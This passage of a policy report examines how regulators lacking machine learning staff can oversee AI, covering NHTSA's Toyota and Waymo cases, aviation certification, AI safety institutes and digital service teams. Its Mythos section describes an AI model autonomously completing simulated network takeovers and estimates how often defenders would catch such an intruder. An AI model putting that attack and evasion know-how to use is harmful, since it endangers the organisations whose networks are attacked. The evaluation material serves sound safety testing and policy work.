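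NHTSA's approach should suit an agency with little machine learning expertise, because a car that runs a red light has failed, whatever software it uses. But someone still has to find out why it failed and whether the repair works. NHTSA had this problem well before it dealt with driverless cars.

### Toyota's electronic throttle

In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the engine's throttle with sensors, wiring and software. Between January 2000 and January 2010, NHTSA received about 2,600 complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyotas, and some drivers suspected that the electronics were the cause.

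NHTSA was poorly equipped to judge whether they were right. Its officials told congressional staff in February 2010 that it employed no electrical or software engineers, according to a letter from the chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2010). Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood told another committee that the agency had 125 engineers, some with electrical expertise, as reported in WardsAuto's *DOT's LaHood Grilled by Congress on NHTSA Abilities, Toyota*. Both statements may be true, since an engineer can have some electrical expertise without being an electrical engineer.

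NHTSA had looked into Toyota's electronic throttle only once, in 2004. Before a technical meeting, its lead investigator told Toyota it could "supplement or disregard" some of his agenda items because he was "not very knowledgeable on this system". He also narrowed the inquiry, which excluded 27 of the 37 complaints that had prompted it. The excluded complaints described long episodes in which the brakes seemed not to work, and NHTSA's staff thought no single defect could open the throttle and disable the brakes at once. The agency could have hired outside experts but did not, and it closed the case in under five months.

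### What NASA examined

In March 2010, under pressure from Congress, NHTSA asked NASA for help. About 30 NASA engineers worked on the study full-time or part-time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA report likely to show no significant electronic defects in Toyota vehicles*. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes access that few regulators of AI have had. The team had unrestricted access to the design drawings and source code, and could test six cars that NHTSA had bought from people who had complained.

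NASA's engineers started with the complaints NHTSA had received. Of the 426,911 about all makes from 2000 to 2010, 9,698 concerned unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those were about Toyotas. NHTSA had told Toyota in 2004 that the rate of complaints about Camrys' speed rose by 400% after it introduced the electronic throttle. NASA compared more models and found that complaints rose slightly after the change for some, fell for others and stayed the same for the rest, but that they did rise after publicity.

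The team then searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a path that could open the throttle without the driver, and found none. It exposed the cars to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels, which made some engines slow or stall but none race. One faulty pedal contained a "tin whisker", a hair-thin metal crystal that had grown between two contacts and partly short-circuited them. A second, very specific electrical fault combined with this one could in theory have opened the throttle without leaving an error code.

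To judge whether that had happened on the road, NASA turned to warranty records. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of the two faults occurs independently in one pedal in 1,000. Both then occur in one pedal in a million, and for every such pedal about 2,000 have only one fault. Most of those would log an error code and bring the car in for repair. NASA did not find large numbers of such repairs, so it considered the explanation implausible. Working out this test took electronics expertise, but the decisive evidence was repair records that NHTSA could have asked for in 2004.

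NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers described, but added that not finding proof did not mean such a fault could not occur. LaHood was less careful in the U.S. Department of Transportation's February 2011 announcement, saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." The known causes remained sticking pedals and floor mats that trapped the pedal, for which Toyota had recalled nearly 8 million vehicles.

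Not everyone accepted the result. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a vehicle safety consultancy, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to work out how the two agencies reached their conclusions. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal Camry crash after a software expert who studied the code testified that it contained dangerous faults. The verdict shows that even 30 engineers with the source code could not settle the matter for everybody, although a jury's verdict isn't an engineering finding.

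### The review of NHTSA's expertise

NHTSA had also commissioned a broader review from the National Research Council, part of the National Academies. The resulting report, *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012), found NHTSA justified in closing the Toyota case. It also defended the agency's reasoning about brakes, provided that investigators still considered whether something about the car had led the driver to press the wrong pedal.

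So NHTSA had probably reached the right answer without software engineers. But the committee found it "troubling" that the agency could not answer questions about the electronics convincingly and needed so much help from NASA. An electronic throttle was simple compared with what carmakers were developing. The committee also warned that software faults, unlike a bent pedal, may leave no physical trace.

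The committee mostly recommended that NHTSA rely on outside expertise, because it thought hiring specialists in everything was unrealistic. It proposed a standing panel of outside experts in software, electronics and human behavior. It also wanted NHTSA to help write industry standards, review what skills its defect investigators would need, and ensure that new cars had data recorders. The committee declined to say how many engineers the agency should hire, because NHTSA had not yet decided what they would do. NHTSA replied that it had already begun to strengthen its electronics expertise, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *More Auto Oversight Needed After Toyota Sudden Acceleration Problems, Panel Says* (2012).

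The recommendation on recorders still looks sound. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed, which suggests that the self-driving software was not to blame (Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026)). If a car records the pedal's position, investigators can answer the question NASA spent ten months on, and they don't need to examine the software to do it.

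### What companies have to report

NHTSA's main source of information on automated vehicles is a reporting order it first issued in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to crashes on public roads if the vehicle's automation was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The order distinguishes automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, from driver assistance that steers and brakes while a person supervises.

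| What happened in the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag going off, or a collision involving a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |

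A company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. The amendment abolished the one-day deadline that applied to the most serious crashes before June 2025 (Mayer Brown, 2025). The four extra days seldom matter to an investigation that lasts months, but they could if a faulty update had just gone out to a whole fleet.

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day, before filing the required report five days later, and the agency opened an investigation. A traffic engineer can judge whether the car was going too fast for a street full of children. But if the company argues that a careful human would have hit the child harder, the regulator also needs someone who can check the simulation behind that claim.

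The order has two large gaps. It collects crash reports but not the miles driven without a crash, so its data alone can't show whether one company's cars are safer than another's. It also defines a crash as a physical impact, so the order doesn't require companies to report dangerous driving without an impact, such as a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus while children are getting off.

### Waymo and the school buses

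That happened in Atlanta in 2025, and someone filmed it. The case shows how much NHTSA could learn without testing the model.

1. **A video.** After a media report about the incident, NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, 2025. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been similar incidents.
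2. **A count.** The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times, as the district wanted, and whether it had a software fix and would file a recall.
3. **A formal demand.** On December 3 NHTSA (2025) sent Waymo an information request as part of its effort to find similar incidents and establish how far the problem extended.
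4. **A recall.** A week later Waymo filed one covering 3,067 vehicles. It admitted that cars which had stopped for a bus, or were stopping, could set off again while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). Every affected car already had new software, which Waymo had finished installing on November 17.
5. **More incidents.** Waymo cars passed buses in Austin again on January 12 and 14, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, began its own inquiry, as the NTSB announced.
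6. **A second look.** On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" to find out whether the fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The first four steps needed almost no machine learning expertise. The regulator reasoned from mileage, a school district supplied the count, and the company described its own fault. A school bus with its lights flashing is also an unusually clear test, because the law specifies what a driver must do.

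The fix was harder to judge. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports from the agency's filing that a majority of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the new software. This proves that the software did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced the rate of incidents. To take invented numbers, 40 incidents in the 100 million miles before the fix and 60 in the 150 million miles after it would both be a rate of 0.4 per million miles. If the cars drove 300 million miles after the fix, the same 60 incidents would mean the rate had halved. People also report more incidents once they know to look for them, as NASA found with Toyota.

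Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone detects it, and school buses mostly stop running in summer.

A regulator can spot a bad repair quickly when the failure is frequent. If cars in one city had been passing two buses a week, and the fix had done nothing, the chance of four weeks without an incident would be about one in 3,000. NHTSA could have asked Waymo and the school districts for weekly counts from November 2025 and known within a month or two whether the fix had made a large difference. Instead it opened its formal review of the fix almost ten months after the January incidents. A machine learning engineer might have shortened the process by asking in December which situations Waymo had tested the new software on, and whether they included the ones in Austin's videos.

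A regulator can also limit where a system operates without knowing why it fails. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026. Within days the company filed two more recalls, one involving closed freeway lanes and one involving places where people direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

### The people who do this work

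NHTSA had 805 employees in fiscal 2024, up from 675 the year before, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2025 it dismissed about 4% of its staff as part of the Trump administration's cuts. A spokesman said the agency was still considerably larger than four years earlier.

The cuts were much deeper in automation. They included three of the seven people who oversaw the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Planetizen's *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (2025), which summarizes a Washington Post report. One dismissed engineer said the number of federal employees able to understand the technology had gone from very small to "almost nonexistent". A dismissed employee is not a neutral source, but losing three people from a team of seven would weaken any office.

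Defect investigators work separately from that team, and the school bus case shows that they remained active. Their technical skills have been a concern for years. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that staff who interpreted statistical tests on carmakers' safety data had no training in statistics. That lack of training would have hampered them in investigating a mechanical throttle too.

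In 2026 NHTSA again turned to outsiders, funding a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of the engineering society SAE International to help develop the first performance standards for automated vehicles (NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). The money would pay for about eight engineers for three years at $200,000 a year each. NHTSA is also updating its technical guidance for the first time since 2017.

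Until those standards exist, the agency has few requirements that a driverless system must meet before it reaches the road. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began a commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or brake pedal. Tesla itself had certified that the car met every applicable standard. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind the certification and of Tesla's view that some standards do not apply to such a car (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). NHTSA does decide before deployment when a company asks for an exemption from the standards. In 2026 it allowed Amazon's Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, under additional oversight.

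Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorize a vehicle as self-driving before people can use it that way. Self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and someone in government will have to decide whether a company's tests show that its vehicle meets this standard.

### How aviation would certify a learned model

The National Research Council compared NHTSA with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in its 2012 review. Both agencies leave most design decisions to the manufacturer, but the FAA checks far more closely how the manufacturer has shown that the design works.

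Aviation regulators cannot judge a system's safety just by waiting for failures. The usual target for a fault that could destroy an airliner is less than one occurrence in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by flying alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without the fault, or roughly 30 years of flying by all the world's airliners. Regulators therefore also examine how engineers designed and checked the system. For conventional software, that includes tracing the code back to written requirements, which engineers can't do with a learned model.

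The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" systems, which stop changing before certification, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt in service. It proposes starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. Engineers can test a learned system much as they test a part, but a learning system may come to behave differently after the regulator has approved it.

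The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone into more detail. In November 2025 it published its first formal proposals on trustworthy AI, after several years of guidance papers, and planned a second set to apply them to particular fields of aviation. They concern models that learn from data and either assist people or work alongside them. EASA calls its central idea "learning assurance": instead of tracing code, the developer has to justify the data and the training process. For a camera system that finds the runway, the evidence might look like this:

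| Evidence | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|
| Operating limits | In which light, weather and types of airport the system may be used |
| Data | That the training images cover all those conditions and have correct labels |
| Testing | How often it errs at airports that played no part in its development |
| Behavior at the limits | That it recognizes, say, a snow-covered runway as unfamiliar and alerts the pilots |
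| Human use | That pilots can tell when to distrust it |

An experienced pilot could review the first and last rows. Reviewing the data and testing rows takes someone who would notice if the developers had reused the "new" airports, as happened with the 12 test days in the grid example.

Even good evidence of this kind will not show that a single model fails only once in a billion times, but engineers can combine the model with an independent check. Suppose the camera misplaces the runway on one landing in 10,000, and a radio system misses one in 10,000 of those errors. A dangerous error then gets through once in 100 million landings. About 30,000 test landings without an error would support each figure with 95% confidence, which is expensive but possible. The calculation holds only if the two systems fail for different reasons, which aviation engineers have long experience of checking.

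### The 737 MAX

Approval in advance works only if the regulator examines the right things. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS used no machine learning, and on each flight it relied on a single sensor of that type.

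The FAA certified the aircraft, but under a long-standing system of delegation, Boeing employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA's specialists did not learn what the final version could do. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

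Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds, and the whole safety case depended on that assumption. Suppose, using invented figures, that the sensor fails ten times a year across the fleet. If pilots cope 99% of the time, there is an average of one crash every ten years. If they cope 80% of the time, there are two a year. To question Boeing's assumption, the FAA needed experts in how pilots behave under stress more than it needed programmers.

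After the first crash, the FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The agency's own analysis, which a congressional committee later disclosed, estimated that without the fix there might be a fatal crash every two or three years. If pilots failed to cope ten times as often as the analysts assumed, there might be one about every three months. The second crash came a little over four months after the first. One interval can't establish a rate, but it should have been obvious that the estimate depended on an assumed rate of pilot failure that nobody had tested well.

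Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and must review assumptions about pilots' behavior before it delegates decisions on critical new features. The Act kept delegation because the FAA could not do all the work itself.

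Most of these reforms would apply equally well to a learned model. The EU's aviation proposals would require a great deal of evidence that only the developer can produce, and a regulator short of machine learning staff will be tempted to let the developer's employees judge that evidence. The FAA had aeronautical engineers who could have understood MCAS if they had known about it, but the same engineers might miss a problem in a learned model even with its full documentation.

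### When evidence from harm comes too late

Road regulators can learn a lot from failures that are common, visible and usually harmless. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses often enough to reveal the fault, and cameras recorded it. If the fault had occurred only once in a billion miles, regulators might not have learned of it until a car killed a child.

Deaths are too rare to guide decisions about a new system. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse than this, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death, which would take almost two and a half years at Waymo's pace of October 2025. The company's engineers would have changed the software many times by then. Regulators can use injuries and near misses as earlier signals, but they need a reason to think that the same faults cause minor and fatal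 crashes.

Software faults can also spread faster than mechanical ones such as worn brakes, because one update can reach 3,000 cars overnight. Suppose an update causes one serious crash per million miles, and those 3,000 cars drive two million miles a week in total. The company should expect two serious crashes in the first week. If it gives the update to only 100 of the cars, it should expect one in about 15 weeks. A regulator can require this kind of gradual release without machine learning staff, and it would greatly reduce the harm from a bad update. But it also delays the evidence, and few companies will wait 15 weeks for every update. Someone has to decide sooner, from tests done before the release, whether the other 2,900 cars should get it.

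## AI safety institutes: does central testing answer a sector's questions?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, often before release. Their staff have the machine learning expertise that most sector regulators lack. But the institutes mostly test general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, while a regulator needs to know what could go wrong at a particular bank or water utility.

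### The British and American institutes

The UK institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak announced the institute that November. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the job of studying the most advanced AI, informing policy and supplying technical tools for regulation. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

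The AI Security Institute has no power over companies. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether it would get binding regulatory functions, and the minister answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The government therefore treats the institute as a source of evidence for sector regulators rather than a replacement for them.

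The American counterpart is part of NIST. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

| | UK institute | US center |
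|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million | About $11 million |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | An acting director, who also heads NIST |
| Main subjects | Cyberattacks, safeguards, human control of AI, persuasion | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign models |
| Access to closed models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |
| Power to make a company hand over a model | None | None |

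Sources differ on the American budget. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) gives $11.0 million and a request for $28.0 million for fiscal 2027, while the think tank IFP puts the current operating budget at $15 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives $10 million, about an eighth of the British figure.

Both bodies have had considerable access to AI models despite lacking legal powers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Few sector regulators have ever had that kind of access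 to a product their firms use.

### How the UK institute found its staff

The AI Security Institute built up a technical staff of more than 100 within about three years, and its leaders have included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It recruited them partly by offering higher pay. In 2025 it advertised salaries of about £145,000 for its most senior researchers, roughly half of it an allowance for technical skill on top of an ordinary civil service salary. The allowance let the institute pay them more without changing the pay scale for everyone else.

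The institute could also offer work that few other employers could. Its researchers have priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, and they test leading models before release. The institute says it is designed "like a startup in the government", with backing from the prime minister's office. A water regulator could pay the same allowance, but it could not easily offer access to unreleased models or a supercomputer.

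Giving each of 20 regulators a full copy of the institute would also cost about £1.3 billion a year. Most of that money would be wasted, because all 20 would be testing the same few models.

The American center shows that a good location in government is not enough. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reports that the center was inviting AI experts to apply in March 2026. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and other staff have left too. This turnover gives specialists with offers from industry good reason to hesitate before joining.

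### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how its staff tested the model's hacking ability, first on separate skills and then on long attacks.

In the tests of separate skills, the model had to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". It succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model had completed any of them.

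A real attack requires many such steps in a row, so the institute had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The testers gave Mythos access to the network and directed it to attack in ten separate attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Mythos completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

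Mythos failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so the institute warned that the failure did not necessarily show it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But they show that a model can carry out a complete attack on this network, which nobody had seen one do before.

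The simulated networks had no active defenders, a caveat the Bank of England later repeated. They also lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. However, the tests may understate the danger, because the model's performance was still improving when it reached the token limit. The institute plans to build networks with monitoring and live defenders.

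### What a regulator has to add

A bank supervisor cannot use the 30% success rate as it stands, because banks have people watching their networks. Suppose that a bank's security team has a 10% chance, at each of the 32 steps, of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. The chance that an attempt succeeds falls to

0.30 × 0.90³² ≈ 1%.

At a small utility the chance of noticing might be only 2% a step:

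0.30 × 0.98³² ≈ 16%.

Both calculations use the same result from the institute. They differ because one organization watches its network more closely than the other, which their regulator is better placed than the institute to find out. Both assume that each step is an independent chance to catch the intruder. But a team that misses the first ten steps may have no sensors on that part of the network, and would then probably miss the next ten as well. Break-in exercises like the Bank of England's CBEST can show how often that happens.

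The institute's test also started with the attacker already inside the network and ended with control of it. A regulator has to work out how an intruder would get in, and what harm control of the network would allow. These are illustrations of what it might find:

| | Large bank | Grid operator | Small water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A likely way in | A software supplier's connection | A remote link for maintenance | Equipment exposed to the internet |
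| Who might notice | A security team on duty all night | Control-room staff | Possibly nobody until morning |
| The worst result | False payments or corrupted records | Customers lose power | Unsafe or interrupted supply |
| What limits the harm | Backups and checks against other banks' records | Manual control and spare generation | Stored water and hand-operated valves |

The bottom row often matters most. A utility that can run its pumps by hand for three days has much less to fear from a takeover than one that can't, even if attackers would succeed equally often against both. The evaluation could have exposed a false claim by Anthropic about its model, but it could not test whether a utility's staff still know how to work the valves, as the utility says they do.

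### How results reach sector regulators

In Britain the routes are mostly informal. The institute publishes many of its results, and its Mythos report referred organizations to basic security advice from the NCSC. Ministers also wrote to business leaders on April 15, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos, warning that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that used to require rare skills (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). The Bank of England, which has direct contact with the institute, based its own assessment on the institute's results.

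A smaller regulator might find it harder to get the institute's attention. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had not confirmed a meeting almost two months after it was requested. The institute may answer regulators faster than it answers parliamentary committees, but it has a limited staff and no public timetable for responding to requests.

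The United States has a more formal route, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute chairs. NIST announced it in November 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members share expertise and equipment, develop tests, and jointly assess risks to national security, including those to critical infrastructure.

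The first members included the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, including Pacific Northwest (PNNL, 2024). The Department of Homeland Security also joined, along with CISA. The EPA, the Department of Transportation and the bank supervisors were not on the list. The energy sector was therefore much better represented than water, which adds to the advantage its laboratories already gave it.

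By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, and evaluators from across government were using it to give feedback on the center's tests. Its status since then is less clear. NIST currently says the center will coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. It does not mention the taskforce or list any regulator of finance, water or transport, though it does not rule them out.

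There is now also a classified testing route. An executive order of June 2, 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop secret tests of models' cyber ability, according to a summary by US Senator Budd (2026). The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The Treasury's involvement should help finance, the sector it coordinates. But if the tests showed that a model could attack a common type of pump controller, the EPA would need a version of the findings that utility staff without security clearance could read before it could pass on a useful warning.

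The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A regulator outside the process cannot tell from public documents which models the government will test or what it will test them for.

There has been little joint work on any one industry. The Bank of England's research with the UK institute on trading and payment agents is probably the best example. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of test questions made with the US center to help agencies judge the risk of using models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). DualChem covers a type of hazard more than an industry. It could help an agency judge whether a model can correctly answer questions about dangerous chemistry,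 but not whether a waterworks' dosing software adds the right amount of chlorine.

### What the institutes seldom test

Much of the AI that sector regulators worry about is not a frontier model. A demand forecast or a credit score may come from a decades-old method. The UK institute was set up to study the most advanced systems, and the US center concentrates on threats such as hacking and chemical weapons, so an old credit model that wrongly rejects one group of applicants fits neither mandate. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that the British reorganization had explicitly removed bias in AI applications from the institute's scope.

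Central testing also leaves a gap for vendors' industrial products, even those that contain a model an institute has tested. Suppose that a vendor uses a well-known language model to read maintenance notes and schedule repairs. In the institute's test, which uses clean text, the model misreads one note in 100. At a particular waterworks, the notes are scans of old handwriting, and it misreads one in 20. Based on the central test, the utility would expect 20 mistakes in 2,000 notes a year, but it will have 100. The test can be accurate for clean text and still miss this problem because it didn't include handwritten pump records.

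A system can also change after installation. The utility may let the product close work orders without approval, connect it to the ordering system, or turn off a warning that staff found annoying. Each change affects the risk, and the model's developer may never hear of it. An inspector who visits the site is more likely to find out than someone testing the model in a laboratory in London or Washington.

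The institutes have good reasons for this division of work. One thorough test of a frontier model helps every industry, while a test of one utility's software mainly helps that utility. With 100 technical staff, the UK institute could not examine thousands of installed systems even if it did nothing else.

An AI safety institute may help sector regulators more by sharing its methods than its results. The UK institute gives away many of its evaluation tools, including the software package Inspect. A regulator or its contractor could use Inspect to test the maintenance product on the utility's own handwritten notes. NIST has published work on the statistics of evaluating language models and on monitoring AI after deployment, and the US center has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that the government buys. Inspect was designed for language models, though, so it would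 be of little use for testing a conventional demand forecast. Someone would also have to choose the test cases, and would need to know that the old notes are the difficult ones.

### Testing by consent

Neither institute can compel a developer to cooperate, so a company can refuse a test when it matters most. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK institute. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, expects voluntary sharing between laboratories and the US government to be insufficient as companies have more to lose from openness.

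The institutes can reply that cooperation has given them more than a legal power alone would. The UK institute says its close work with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop models and lets it support their safety decisions. A company compelled to hand over a model might supply the minimum and explain nothing. This is a fair argument for cooperation, but a legal power held in reserve need not prevent it. Bank supervisors can compel firms to provide information and still have long, frank conversations with them.

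Testing open-weight models can partly make up for a lack of access to closed ones. Anyone can test them, and the AI Security Institute has found them only months behind closed models in cyber tests. If a developer withheld a closed model, the institute could learn roughly what such a model can do by testing an open one later. However, attackers would have access to the open model by about the time regulators received the warning.

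Sector regulators also have some leverage. A bank supervisor could tell banks not to put a model in charge of payments unless its developer had let an independent body test it. That would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate, but it wouldn't address the risk from a model that banks don't buy and criminals might steal.

### Mandates that change

An institute within a government department can lose its subject area or its freedom to publish without a legislative vote. The US center has had three names under two presidents. In June 2026, Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its test findings. In November, the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics it quoted worry that the White House could alter or mute the findings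 in deference to the industry.

The halt seems partial. NIST's list of the center's work includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and draft guidance on evaluation, open for comment until February 22, 2027. The halt may apply mainly to American developers' models, the ones American banks and utilities are most likely to use.

People who favor closer ties with the White House argue that the center could gain prominence and perhaps money. A House committee approved a bill in June to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but it would protect regulators' access to results only if it required the center to share them.

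Britain's institute has been steadier, with long-term funding commitments and cyber testing that has continued since 2023. Its change of name made little difference to supervisors worried about hackers, but those worried about unfair lending could no longer expect its help with bias.

### Results that a regulator cannot question

A regulator without machine learning expertise may accept a test result simply because an institute produced it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" without evidence they can verify. The same caution applies to tests of AI. If an agency learns only that a model "passed" a classified test, it can't ask how many attempts the testers made or whether the simulated network had defenders.

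The UK institute's best reply is how it reported on Mythos. It disclosed the number of attempts, the token limit, the absence of defenders and the reason for the failure on the industrial network. A reader with some training can use these details to judge how far each result applies beyond the test.

The institute's next results show why that training matters. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes results for a newer version of Mythos, which the institute published on May 13, five weeks after Anthropic announced the model. The newer version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier one. By itself that is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good models with a true success rate of 45% would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 13% of the time. But the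 newer version also completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, which no model had completed before.

A water regulator that read only the April headline, that Mythos failed the industrial test, might have told utilities they had time to prepare. But the institute had already reported that the model got stuck on the office computers, before it reached the industrial equipment. Someone at the regulator needed to read that detail and realize that a model that got past those computers might do much better.

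## Can regulators hire and keep technical staff? Lessons from digital service teams

A regulator needs at least a few people who understand machine learning, even if it shares a team with other agencies or only checks the work of outside evaluators. Governments had a similar shortage of software engineers in the 2010s and responded by creating digital service teams, units of technologists who build or repair public digital services. Plenty of skilled people were willing to join, but the teams had more trouble with hiring rules, funding and changes of government.

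### What the teams did and how they recruited

Britain set up the Government Digital Service (GDS) in 2011. It hired developers and designers from outside the civil service and replaced hundreds of government websites with one, GOV.UK. Other departments also needed approval for their larger digital projects, which gave GDS influence over them.

The United States followed in 2014, after the HealthCare.gov insurance website failed at launch. The US Digital Service (USDS), in the White House budget office, sent small teams to rescue important projects. Its *2016 Report to Congress* lists visa processing and veterans' disability claims among them. The other team, 18F, belonged to the General Services Administration (GSA) and worked more like a consultancy. Agencies paid 18F to build software or help them buy it.

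18F had little difficulty hiring. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016) found that the team grew from 33 people to 201 in two years. It hired mostly under special authorities that let it skip the usual competition. 93% of its posts were for a limited term, typically two years with an option of two more. Almost 80% of its staff were in the top two grades of the ordinary federal pay scale.

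### Results and costs

GAO's *Digital Service Programs* (2016) surveyed agency managers who had worked with the two American teams, 18F and USDS. Of the 26 who answered about 18F, 23 were satisfied, as were all nine who answered about USDS. Managers' satisfaction doesn't prove that services improved, and GAO wanted both teams to measure what their work achieved. 18F eventually did. USDS reported on individual projects but never set such measures for its work as a whole, and the budget office told GAO in 2022 and 2024 that it would take no further action.

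18F was supposed to recover its costs from fees. By June 2016 it had lost $31.66 million, partly because its staff spent only 48% of their time on billable work. Staff started billable work on 50 of its 202 agreements before those agreements were final. The larger GSA division that 18F joined also expected to lose about $29 million in 2023, according to Government Executive (2023).

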